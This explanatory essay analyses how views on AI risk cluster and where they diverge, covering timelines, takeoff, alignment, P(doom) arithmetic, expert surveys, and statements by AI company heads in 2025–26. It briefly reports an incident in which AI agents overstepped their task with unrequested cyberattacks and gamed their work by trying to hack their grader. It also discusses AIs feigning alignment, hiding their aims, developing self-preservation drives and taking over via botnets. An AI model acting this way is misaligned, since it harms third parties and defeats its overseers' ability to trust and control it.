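# Unusual combinations of views on AI risk, and whether the views depend on each other

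## What are the usual packages of views on AI risk, and what counts as breaking one?

Researchers, company heads and forecasters disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 46% from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, while some other experts put the chance at effectively zero. People in the field call such an estimate a person's P(doom).

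People who differ on P(doom) usually differ on other questions too, such as how soon very capable AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control, and their answers tend to come in sets. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's overall view of AI risk. A package is a set of answers to several cruxes that people commonly hold together. Someone has a cross-cutting position if they take some answers from one package and some from another. Such people are evidence on whether the beliefs in a package depend on each other. Two beliefs are strictly independent in a group if knowing a member's answer to one doesn't help you predict their answer to the other.

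### Four cruxes

Timelines are a person's estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and "short" means within about ten years. The usual level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, but the term has no fixed meaning, so the level needs stating. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, set the level at AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked about "human-level AI", which can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in *Asterisk* magazine, use "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at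 least as well as top humans. A person can expect superhuman research AI in 2028 and strong AGI in 2040 without contradiction.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. People who expect a fast takeoff usually argue that once AI can do AI research, each generation will speed up work on the next, so the transition will take months or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think something outside the software will hold progress back, such as the need to learn from real-world use.

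Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. The main disagreement is about how hard alignment will be for systems more capable than the people checking them.

The quality of society's response is the vaguest of the four. It covers whether AI companies, governments and everyone else would notice a dangerous system in time, agree on what to do and contain it.

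Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, divides the technical questions more finely, into how far the current approach can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether future AI will basically remain a tool. The current approach mostly means large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind today's chatbots and agents. How far someone thinks LLMs can go affects their timelines, how much they think AI can improve AI affects their view of takeoff, and whether they think AI will remain a tool affects their view of alignment.

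### How the answers combine

A simple product connects the cruxes to an overall estimate:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(AI of the stated level by then) × P(it is misaligned, given that) × P(society fails to stop it, given both) + P(catastrophe by a route that needs no misalignment)

The final term should cover only cases not already included in the product. The date also applies to the third factor, since AI that arrives in 2039 might do its damage in 2045.

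Takeoff speed has no factor of its own, but it affects the others. A fast takeoff leaves less time to find out whether a system is misaligned and less time to react. Timelines can also affect the other factors, if early arrival means that alignment research is less advanced. The multiplication is valid whether or not the beliefs are independent, because each factor is already conditional on the ones before it. It goes wrong if someone multiplies a person's answers to three separate questions asked without any conditions.

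Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe supposing that someone builds AI of the stated level. Unconditional risk also takes in the chance that nobody builds it by the date. Three invented people show why the difference matters (the final term is left out for simplicity):

| | AI by 2040 | Misaligned, given that | Society fails, given both | Conditional risk | Risk by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
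| Ana | 90% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Cleo | 90% | 80% | 5% | 4% | 3.6% |

Ben and Cleo have similar P(doom)s for different reasons. Ben agrees with Ana about everything except the date. If he thinks AI of this level is 90% likely by 2100, and his other answers stay the same, his risk by 2100 is 18% too. Real forecasters who expect slow change can also give large long-run risks. Cleo thinks alignment is harder than either Ana or Ben does, but trusts society to cope.

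The final term covers misuse of AI, for example for weapons or cyberattacks, and what McLean's interviewees called structural risks: instability, extreme inequality, the gradual disempowerment of people and the collapse of institutions. In the survey behind MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These figures aren't comparable to a P(doom) for extinction, because the risks studied include fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy.

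Public P(doom) figures rarely come with enough detail to fill in the formula. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that many experts give no time span and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe. Most of McLean's interviewees took "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at Harvard University, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" but didn't specify a date.

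Timelines can also rest on unstated assumptions. In August 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Until then, its supporting documents had implied that the dates were adjusted for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. Anyone who expects a slowdown would therefore use a lower first factor than those dates suggest.

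### Two familiar packages

Readers associate the package "soon, hard, fast, dangerous" with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published in April 2025. In November 2025, the median date for strong AGI was 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. The group's newest forecast is for an earlier milestone, when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this to happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. They expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. They think alignment then becomes critical, because other ways of controlling AI will fail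 as systems become increasingly superhuman, and a fast takeoff would leave governments little time to respond.

The opposite package is "late, easy, slow, safe". The best-known view close to this package comes from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* also appeared in April 2025. They expect AI to become very important, but gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because firms and institutions take a long time to adopt a technology and reorganise around it. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think strong AGI would take a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace, and that developers can't produce it in a lab by scaling up LLMs. They therefore think society has time to adapt and to build defences as problems appear.

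The word "easy" does not describe Kapoor and Narayanan's view well. In the joint article, they and the *AI 2027* team agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests do not detect. They disagree about what happens next. Kapoor and Narayanan think other controls can help manage the effects, so their optimism is more about the formula's third factor than its second. Much of it is also about the first. They accept that strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal at all, and that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

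The *AI 2027* team and Kapoor and Narayanan each seem to regard their own views as a fairly coherent whole. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team says that "fast" versus "slow" almost, but not quite, sums up the disagreement, which it calls paradigmatic. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan spend a section explaining why a middle ground is hard to find.

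### Field's survey of 111 experts

These are the views of a few prominent writers. For AI experts more generally, the most direct evidence on packages is Field's survey. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the project. About 10% replied. The 111 participants rated their familiarity with eight concepts and their agreement with nine statements, which Field had distilled from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. They then read one of four short passages and rated the statements again. Before the reading, the answers to seven of the statements were as follows (means are on a scale from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree):

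| Statement, shortened | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
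| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of belief. People with the "controllable tool" view tend to think that AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. They also want AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they think researchers should worry about catastrophe. This split looks a lot like the one between the two packages, at least on alignment and danger.

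But the clusters group statements, not people. Field took the statements with the strongest correlations and linked each pair that had a correlation of at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so there can be many exceptions. For example, 43% say the risks are overstated and 77% say researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must say both. It is sensible to hold both views, even though they belong to different clusters. Safety researchers and everyone else also believe in self-preservation drives at nearly the same rate, although that belief is supposed to distinguish the "agent" view.

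The survey also provides less information about timelines than it first appears to, because Field asked when we *should* build AGI, not when it will come. The closest item to a forecast is the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, which combines a view on timing with a judgement about what deserves worry. None of the nine statements covers takeoff or a numerical P(doom).

The survey had a 10% response rate, so people with strong feelings about the topic may well be over-represented, and only 87 participants reached the final third. I would not rely much on the safety researchers' average scores, because this group makes up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people at most, and came mainly from one fellowship. The averages are all whole sevenths, which is what seven people would produce.

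Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 21% of participants knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Participants who knew it were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, but the causation could easily run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Reading passages during the survey barely changed participants' answers, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

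A larger poll points the same way as Field's on the prospects of current methods. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that 76% of 475 researchers told the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The association's report came out in March 2025, well before the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues describe, so many of those researchers may have changed their minds.

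### Divisions among the worried

Even people who work on AI risk full time do not share one package. The researcher Richard Ngo, in *Five clusters of alignment researchers*, an informal post from 2024 or earlier, sorted colleagues like this:

- The MIRI cluster, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts P(doom) very high, because of instrumental convergence and the possibility that an AI will pretend to be aligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are central members.
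- The structural risk cluster (Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger, Andrew Critch) also thinks doom is more likely than not, but for different reasons, such as competition and interactions among many AI systems.
- The Constellation cluster, which takes its name from a shared office, is more optimistic than either and concentrates on AI that seeks power. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Holden Karnofsky belong here.
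- The prosaic cluster (Dario Amodei, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever) prefers experiments to conceptual arguments and generally has short timelines.
- The mainstream cluster (Scott Aaronson, David Bau) is closest to ordinary machine learning and typically worries more about misuse than misalignment.

Ngo calls any such division "very lossy", and the memberships are one person's impressions. Still, the list separates views that the "soon, hard, fast, dangerous" package combines. The MIRI and structural clusters reach similar numbers for different reasons, and Ngo doesn't describe the cluster he singles out for short timelines as expecting doom. *aog's Shortform* divides people more coarsely, picking out two especially influential scenes, one that wants to pause or stop AI development and one that works with the AI companies on practical safety techniques.

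McLean interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found similar splits. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be broadly like the LLMs of the time, and four thought it would be quite different. Four considered a very fast takeoff likely, and one considered it unlikely. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Not everyone addressed every question, and nobody from MIRI took part, so the counts show only that these disagreements exist among people who take the risk seriously.

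### A working test

If departures from a package are this common, one unusual answer is not enough to make a position cross-cutting. A more useful test is to take the package you would expect from a person's timelines and check whether the person departs from it on at least two other cruxes, in their own words and with dates.

P(doom) does not count as one of the two departures, because it results from the other answers and including it would count the same disagreement twice. By this standard, Kapoor and Narayanan are not cross-cutting. They expect slow change and trust society to manage it, which fits their package, and they depart from the package only on alignment.

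The person's own words matter because labels often change meaning from one context to another. Ngo's list is a reason to read what Amodei or Leike has written, but it isn't enough to establish what either believes about takeoff or governments.

A forecast needs a time span and a stated level of AI, or else Ben's 4% and Cleo's 3.6% look like the same opinion. A person's statements also need to come from roughly the same period, because pairing a timeline from one year with a risk estimate from another can easily produce a combination of views that nobody ever held. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2028. By that November it was 2030, and the group's forecasts have since moved earlier again.

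## Why do some heads of AI companies expect powerful AI soon but give modest risk estimates?

The heads of the leading AI companies seem to be the most public exceptions to the "soon, hard, fast, dangerous" package of views. Some expect extremely capable AI within a few years and keep building it, which suggests that they don't expect disaster. Journalists most often quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who owns the chatbot Grok. Their views have shifted over the past two years, so the date of each statement matters.

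### What they expect, and when they said it

Amodei's forecasts are the most specific. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines. The company meant, among other things, systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei has since loosened the forecast a little. In January 2026 he wrote that such AI might be one or two years away, or longer, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The following month he told Patel (2026), in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he expected it in one to three years and was nearly certain of it by 2035.

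Hassabis has shortened his forecast the most. For a long time he said AGI was at least five to ten years off, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Early in 2026 he shortened this to three to five years, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three. He sets a high bar for AGI, defining it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same interview. In February he also proposed an "Einstein test", which would give an AI only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and check whether it could work out by itself what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

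Altman and Musk gave no date for AGI in their remarks about risk. The closest Musk came was predicting that money won't matter in ten years because AI will make everything abundant. Altman didn't agree when a reporter asked him about this prediction in July 2026, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

The risk figures come from interviews and public events. Amodei gave his at a conference in September 2025, after saying that he hates the term P(doom), as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports. The same article puts Musk's estimate at "as high as 20%", while Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026) puts it at 10–20%. Hassabis gave no number in his October interview, but he has expressed concern, describing the present as a "precious window before AGI arrives" in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis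 calls for 'urgent action'*.

| | AI level and date expected | Risk stated | Outcome and time span | Date of risk statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "Powerful AI" in one to three years (February 2026) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no time span | September 2025 |
| Altman | No date | "Very low"; declined to give a number or range | AI wipes out humanity; no time span | July 2026 |
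| Hassabis | AGI in two to three years (October 2026) | No number | None | None |
| Musk | No date for AGI | 10–20% | P(doom), with no definition or time span | In press reports of September 2025 and September 2026 |

### Are these estimates modest?

Their risk estimates mostly aren't modest. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate famous for warning about AI, puts the chance of human extinction at 10–20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Musk gives the same range. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that the odds of extinction within the next decade are over 10%. Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Only Hubinger's estimate has a time span, and it has already been misquoted. A few days later, the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*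 (paddo, 2026) changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which would end in about 2030.

When asked about AI destroying humanity, Amodei answered in his own terms, giving a 25% chance of things going badly and a 75% chance of things going "really, really well". Extinction could make up any share of the 25%. The two figures also leave no chance of a mediocre future, so he probably didn't mean the split precisely.

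These figures look modest only compared with Yampolskiy's near-certainty of doom or the views of the MIRI cluster. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers the risk low. He thinks any number is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Of the four company leaders, only Altman also describes the risk as low, and his "very low" referred to the end of humanity, a narrower outcome than the one Amodei had in mind.

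So none of the four has clearly said both that powerful AI is near and that the risk is low. Amodei has given a near date and a substantial risk, Hassabis a near date but no risk figure, Altman a low risk but no date, and Musk a substantial risk but no date. Their level of optimism still needs explaining. If someone thinks that AI will soon speed up its own development and that nobody has solved alignment, you might expect them to think doom is more likely than not.

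### Their reasons for hope

Amodei's main answer, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and on how governments act. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, though never zero.

Someone can honestly put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and also say that it could be very small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if companies and governments choose well and 45% if they choose badly, and that both are equally likely. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 45% = 25%. The hope of a very small risk is justified only to the extent that there are good reasons to think good choices would work.

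Altman has put the most weight on learning from use. In an August 2026 interview, summarised in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he argued that real deployment, incident reports and repeated correction improve safety more than rehearsals inside a lab do. He thinks ChatGPT's record with a billion users confirms this.

The method works if failures are visible and small enough to recover from. The most serious test of it in 2026 was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a swarm of AI agents launched unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its work. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

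An optimist can see this as the method working, since the industry learned something from a failure that did little damage. Amodei, however, thinks a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage, and he worries that in 6–12 months one could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Both readings seem partly right. Learning from incidents works as long as the fix arrives before a much more capable system does, and faster progress leaves less time to find the fix. ChatGPT's record with individual users is also weak evidence about large groups of agents working on their own.

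Another reason for hope is that developers can already steer their models fairly well. Throughout training, Anthropic uses a set of values and principles that it calls a constitution, which Amodei presented in January as an answer to the risk of AI acting against people's wishes. The evidence since then is mixed at best. Amodei acknowledges that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so the constitution doesn't reliably prevent them.

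People inside the companies also openly acknowledge the limits. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Hubinger said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it arrives before alignment is more robust. These statements don't mean that today's models usually misbehave, but they weaken the inference that developers who can steer today's models will be able to steer far more capable ones, especially if AI designs them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic accepts that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of losing control.

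Another argument is that careful builders are better than careless ones. Amodei calls his version the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that although Anthropic has more influence when it leads, leading also speeds up the whole field.

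Events in September 2026 offer some support for this argument. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI on the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his reply, in which he called it "a great idea". But Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing pretraining research at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic that week and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. The bigger problem is that a careful developer may well be safer than a careless one and still be dangerous. Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the overall risk also depends on what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. It assumes that others would build the technology anyway, an assumption critics call technological determinism.

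Finally, all of them talk about enormous benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Hassabis expects AI to have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. In 2025 he even spoke of colonising the galaxy "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). He also thinks cures are the best way to calm the public's fear of AI. The cures are still some way off, even at Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, which planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026.

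Large benefits can justify taking a risk, but they don't make it smaller. Someone could think catastrophe 25% likely and still want to build AI, because they value the benefits in the other 75% of cases so highly or because they expect a worse outcome if someone else builds it. This helps explain why the leaders keep building AI, but it doesn't support Altman's estimate of "very low" risk.

Amodei probably has a cross-cutting position under the working test, which requires two departures from the expected package. He expects powerful AI soon and thinks AI has begun to speed up its own development, which fits the package. His two departures are his beliefs that developers can build powerful AI safely and that companies and governments can still make the choices that keep the risk small. His risk figure does not count toward the test. The other three have not said enough about dates, takeoff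 and alignment together to be classified.

### Does commercial interest explain it?

A simpler explanation is that these people have AI to sell. Critics say a leader may call the risk low to reassure investors and regulators, or call it high to advertise how powerful the product is. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Many people took Hubinger's statement as "fear marketing" because it came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

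A call to slow down can also protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this point about Amodei's September essay. Anthropic was leading the race by then, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and was talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. He mainly objects to who sets the pace, because he doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

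The objection that commercial interest shapes these risk estimates is weak in its general form because it can explain very different estimates. If commercial interest explains "very low" and 25% equally well, it predicts neither. The objection is stronger when applied to particular decisions, where it's possible to ask who paid for what.

One reply is that alarming statements harm the companies' own interests. Amodei says that people have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators, and that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. OpenAI's delayed stock market listing is easier to check than Amodei's own account. Altman called the listing "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and put it off until 2027. This looks like a real sacrifice, although a public panic about extinction is also a bad time to sell shares. The September coverage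 reports no similar delay by Anthropic. Amodei also promises in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the essay is a poor example of a company speaking against its own interests. Opening the company to outside evaluators before anyone else had agreed to do so is a better example.

The other reply is that people without a stake in these companies say similar things. Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that by June 2025 at least ten people had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. People are unlikely to give up jobs like these as marketing.

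But while these people agree with the leaders that the danger is serious, many of them don't agree that the companies should carry on. Amodei said he agreed much more than he disagreed with Coxon, who had accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Four days after the resignation, he published a plan under which Anthropic would go on building. As paddo remarks, their disagreement was never about the facts. Commercial interest therefore seems to explain the decision to keep building better than it explains the risk figures.

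Even a fully self-interested statement can be true. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) proposes a camp for people who think both that the AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone. People outside the companies who expect powerful AI soon and think the risk is low are better cases for finding out whether those two views go together for reasons other than money.

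### What changed in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) emphasized getting through the danger. He called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and said he believed deeply in "our ability to prevail". Quartz took the essay's uncomfortable conclusion to be that the prize is too large for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow down. Later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

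By September Amodei was asking for the race itself to slow down. Pachocki's statement was public by 6 September, Coxon resigned on the 8th, and Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the 12th. The paper proposes three steps. Companies would first bring in outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

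The other three responded within days. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward". The reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk had backed a slowdown were accurate, but the slowdown they backed was fairly mild. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him describing a change from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". In November he still called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, while proposing laws that would include speed limits on self-improving AI.

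Amodei's policy clearly changed, but it is harder to say whether his risk estimate did, because the press was still quoting his old figures in September 2026. He said he changed the policy because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. Both reasons suggest that he now sees more danger in continuing at full speed.

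He also gave a reason that doesn't depend on the risk having risen. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now that the models are worth studying.

An estimate could also stay at 25% because two changes cancel out. In the invented example above, suppose faster progress raises the risk under bad choices from 45% to 65%, while the new support for pacing raises the chance of good choices from a half to two thirds. The total is 2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 65%, which is still 25%.

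Altman's policy seems to have changed more than his worries. In August he named two main fears, that people would lose control of AI and that the effort to prevent this would concentrate power in too few hands. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he named much the same two on 14 September. But in August he described safety as improving through deployment, while in September he wanted safety and alignment techniques to "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities".

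He has not said whether he still considers the odds of extinction "very low". But he told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is OK, and that he would go against his investors if he needed to pause or stop. Taken literally, the first statement would rule out even a very low risk, so OpenAI would have to stop now. He presumably means that he would not accept a risk above some level, but he hasn't said what that level is.

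Musk's three words give no estimate or reasons, so they can't show that either has changed. Hassabis is the oddest case. A month after praising Amodei's essay, he brought his AGI forecast forward, which suggests either that he doesn't expect a slowdown to delay AGI much or that his forecast doesn't account for one. In the same interview, he argued that regulating a technology before people understand it almost guarantees bad rules, and that bad rules are worse than none, yet Amodei's plan needs governments for every step after the first.

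## How do people outside the companies argue for short timelines and low risk?

People who don't sell AI also argue that the risk is low, and some publish their calculations. Many were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Some of the book's critics have a stake in the debate. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) were answering people who had told them that their own work would destroy the world. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is a clearer example of an outside critic. In a review of the book from around the start of 2026, he put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He defended the figure that February in Doom Debates'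 *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026).

### Adelstein's five steps

Adelstein lists five things that could prevent this outcome. He estimates the chance that each one works, supposing that those before it have failed.

| What could prevent doom | Chance it works | Chance it fails | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Current training methods avoid catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 30% | 27% |
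| Researchers find better methods | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

His better methods include reading a model's internal workings, building lie detectors, testing models in fake environments where they could misbehave, and using AI to do alignment research. He expects near misses because an AI that wants to take over would have that goal before it had the ability. It might try and fail, or carry out a scheme that kills many people, and he thinks governments would then respond as some did to nuclear power after Chernobyl. Even if they didn't, an AI might need experiments that it couldn't hide, or there might be no cheap technology that can kill everyone.

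Adelstein thinks even a 2.6% risk makes death by misaligned AI much more likely than death in a car accident, and he urges his readers to work on alignment. The figure covers only misaligned AI. He puts the risk that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as through human misuse, at about 8%. If the two risks don't overlap, his total is around 10%, which is the bottom of Geoffrey Hinton's range.

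The 2.6% figure isn't clearly a short-timelines estimate either. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a long reply, MIRI researcher Max Harms reports asking Adelstein what period the 90% chance of building superintelligent agents covers. Adelstein said he meant any time "till the very distant future", though he also describes progress as rapid, with no sign of stopping. If he expects superintelligence within about ten years, his position is cross-cutting, because he departs from the usual package on both alignment and society's response.

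The figure also can't be compared directly with the book's near-certainty. The book's title is about what happens if superintelligence is built, whereas two of Adelstein's five steps involve people not building it, or building it and then banning it. Harms objects that the book asks for a ban, so the chance of one shouldn't count as disagreement with it. Without those two steps, Adelstein's estimate would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7.2%, which is almost three times the headline figure but still far below what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

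### The trouble with multiplying linked steps

Yudkowsky calls the main danger in this kind of calculation the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one takes full account of the earlier failures, but people rarely adjust enough. If current training has failed to align superintelligence, that suggests alignment is harder than we thought, so the other methods are more likely to fail too.

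Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 25% chance that alignment is a stubborn problem, and that current training and better methods each have a 90% chance of failing if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Before we know which kind of problem it is, each has a 30% chance of failing (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), the same as Adelstein's figures. But if current training fails, the chance that the problem is stubborn rises from 25% to 75%, and the chance that better methods also fail rises to 70% (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). Both therefore fail 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7), compared with the 9% we would get by multiplying 30% by 30%.

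The same cause could weaken the last two safeguards. An AI that has defeated every alignment method may be good at hiding its aims, so people would see fewer near misses. It would probably also be very capable. The table shows Adelstein's total under these less favourable assumptions. The 70% for better methods comes from the example, and the two changed figures below it are guesses.

| Chance that each safeguard fails | Adelstein | Alignment steps linked | All later steps linked |
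|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Current training | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Better methods | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Shutdown after a near miss | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| AI unable to win | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Resulting risk | 2.6% | 6.0% | 12.6% |

The last column is almost five times Adelstein's result, although it keeps his figures for the first two steps.

Adelstein denies committing the fallacy, writing that he is "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He contrasts his argument with the forecaster Nate Silver's case against Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, which listed the stages Trump would have to survive. A candidate who got through the first three would very likely get through the rest. Adelstein doesn't think AI doom is like that, because even if alignment fails and no warning comes, people might still survive.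 He also points out that people make the opposite mistake, forgetting to multiply when an argument needs many things to be true. Even with a 90% chance of failure at each of the five steps, the chance that all five fail is only 59%.

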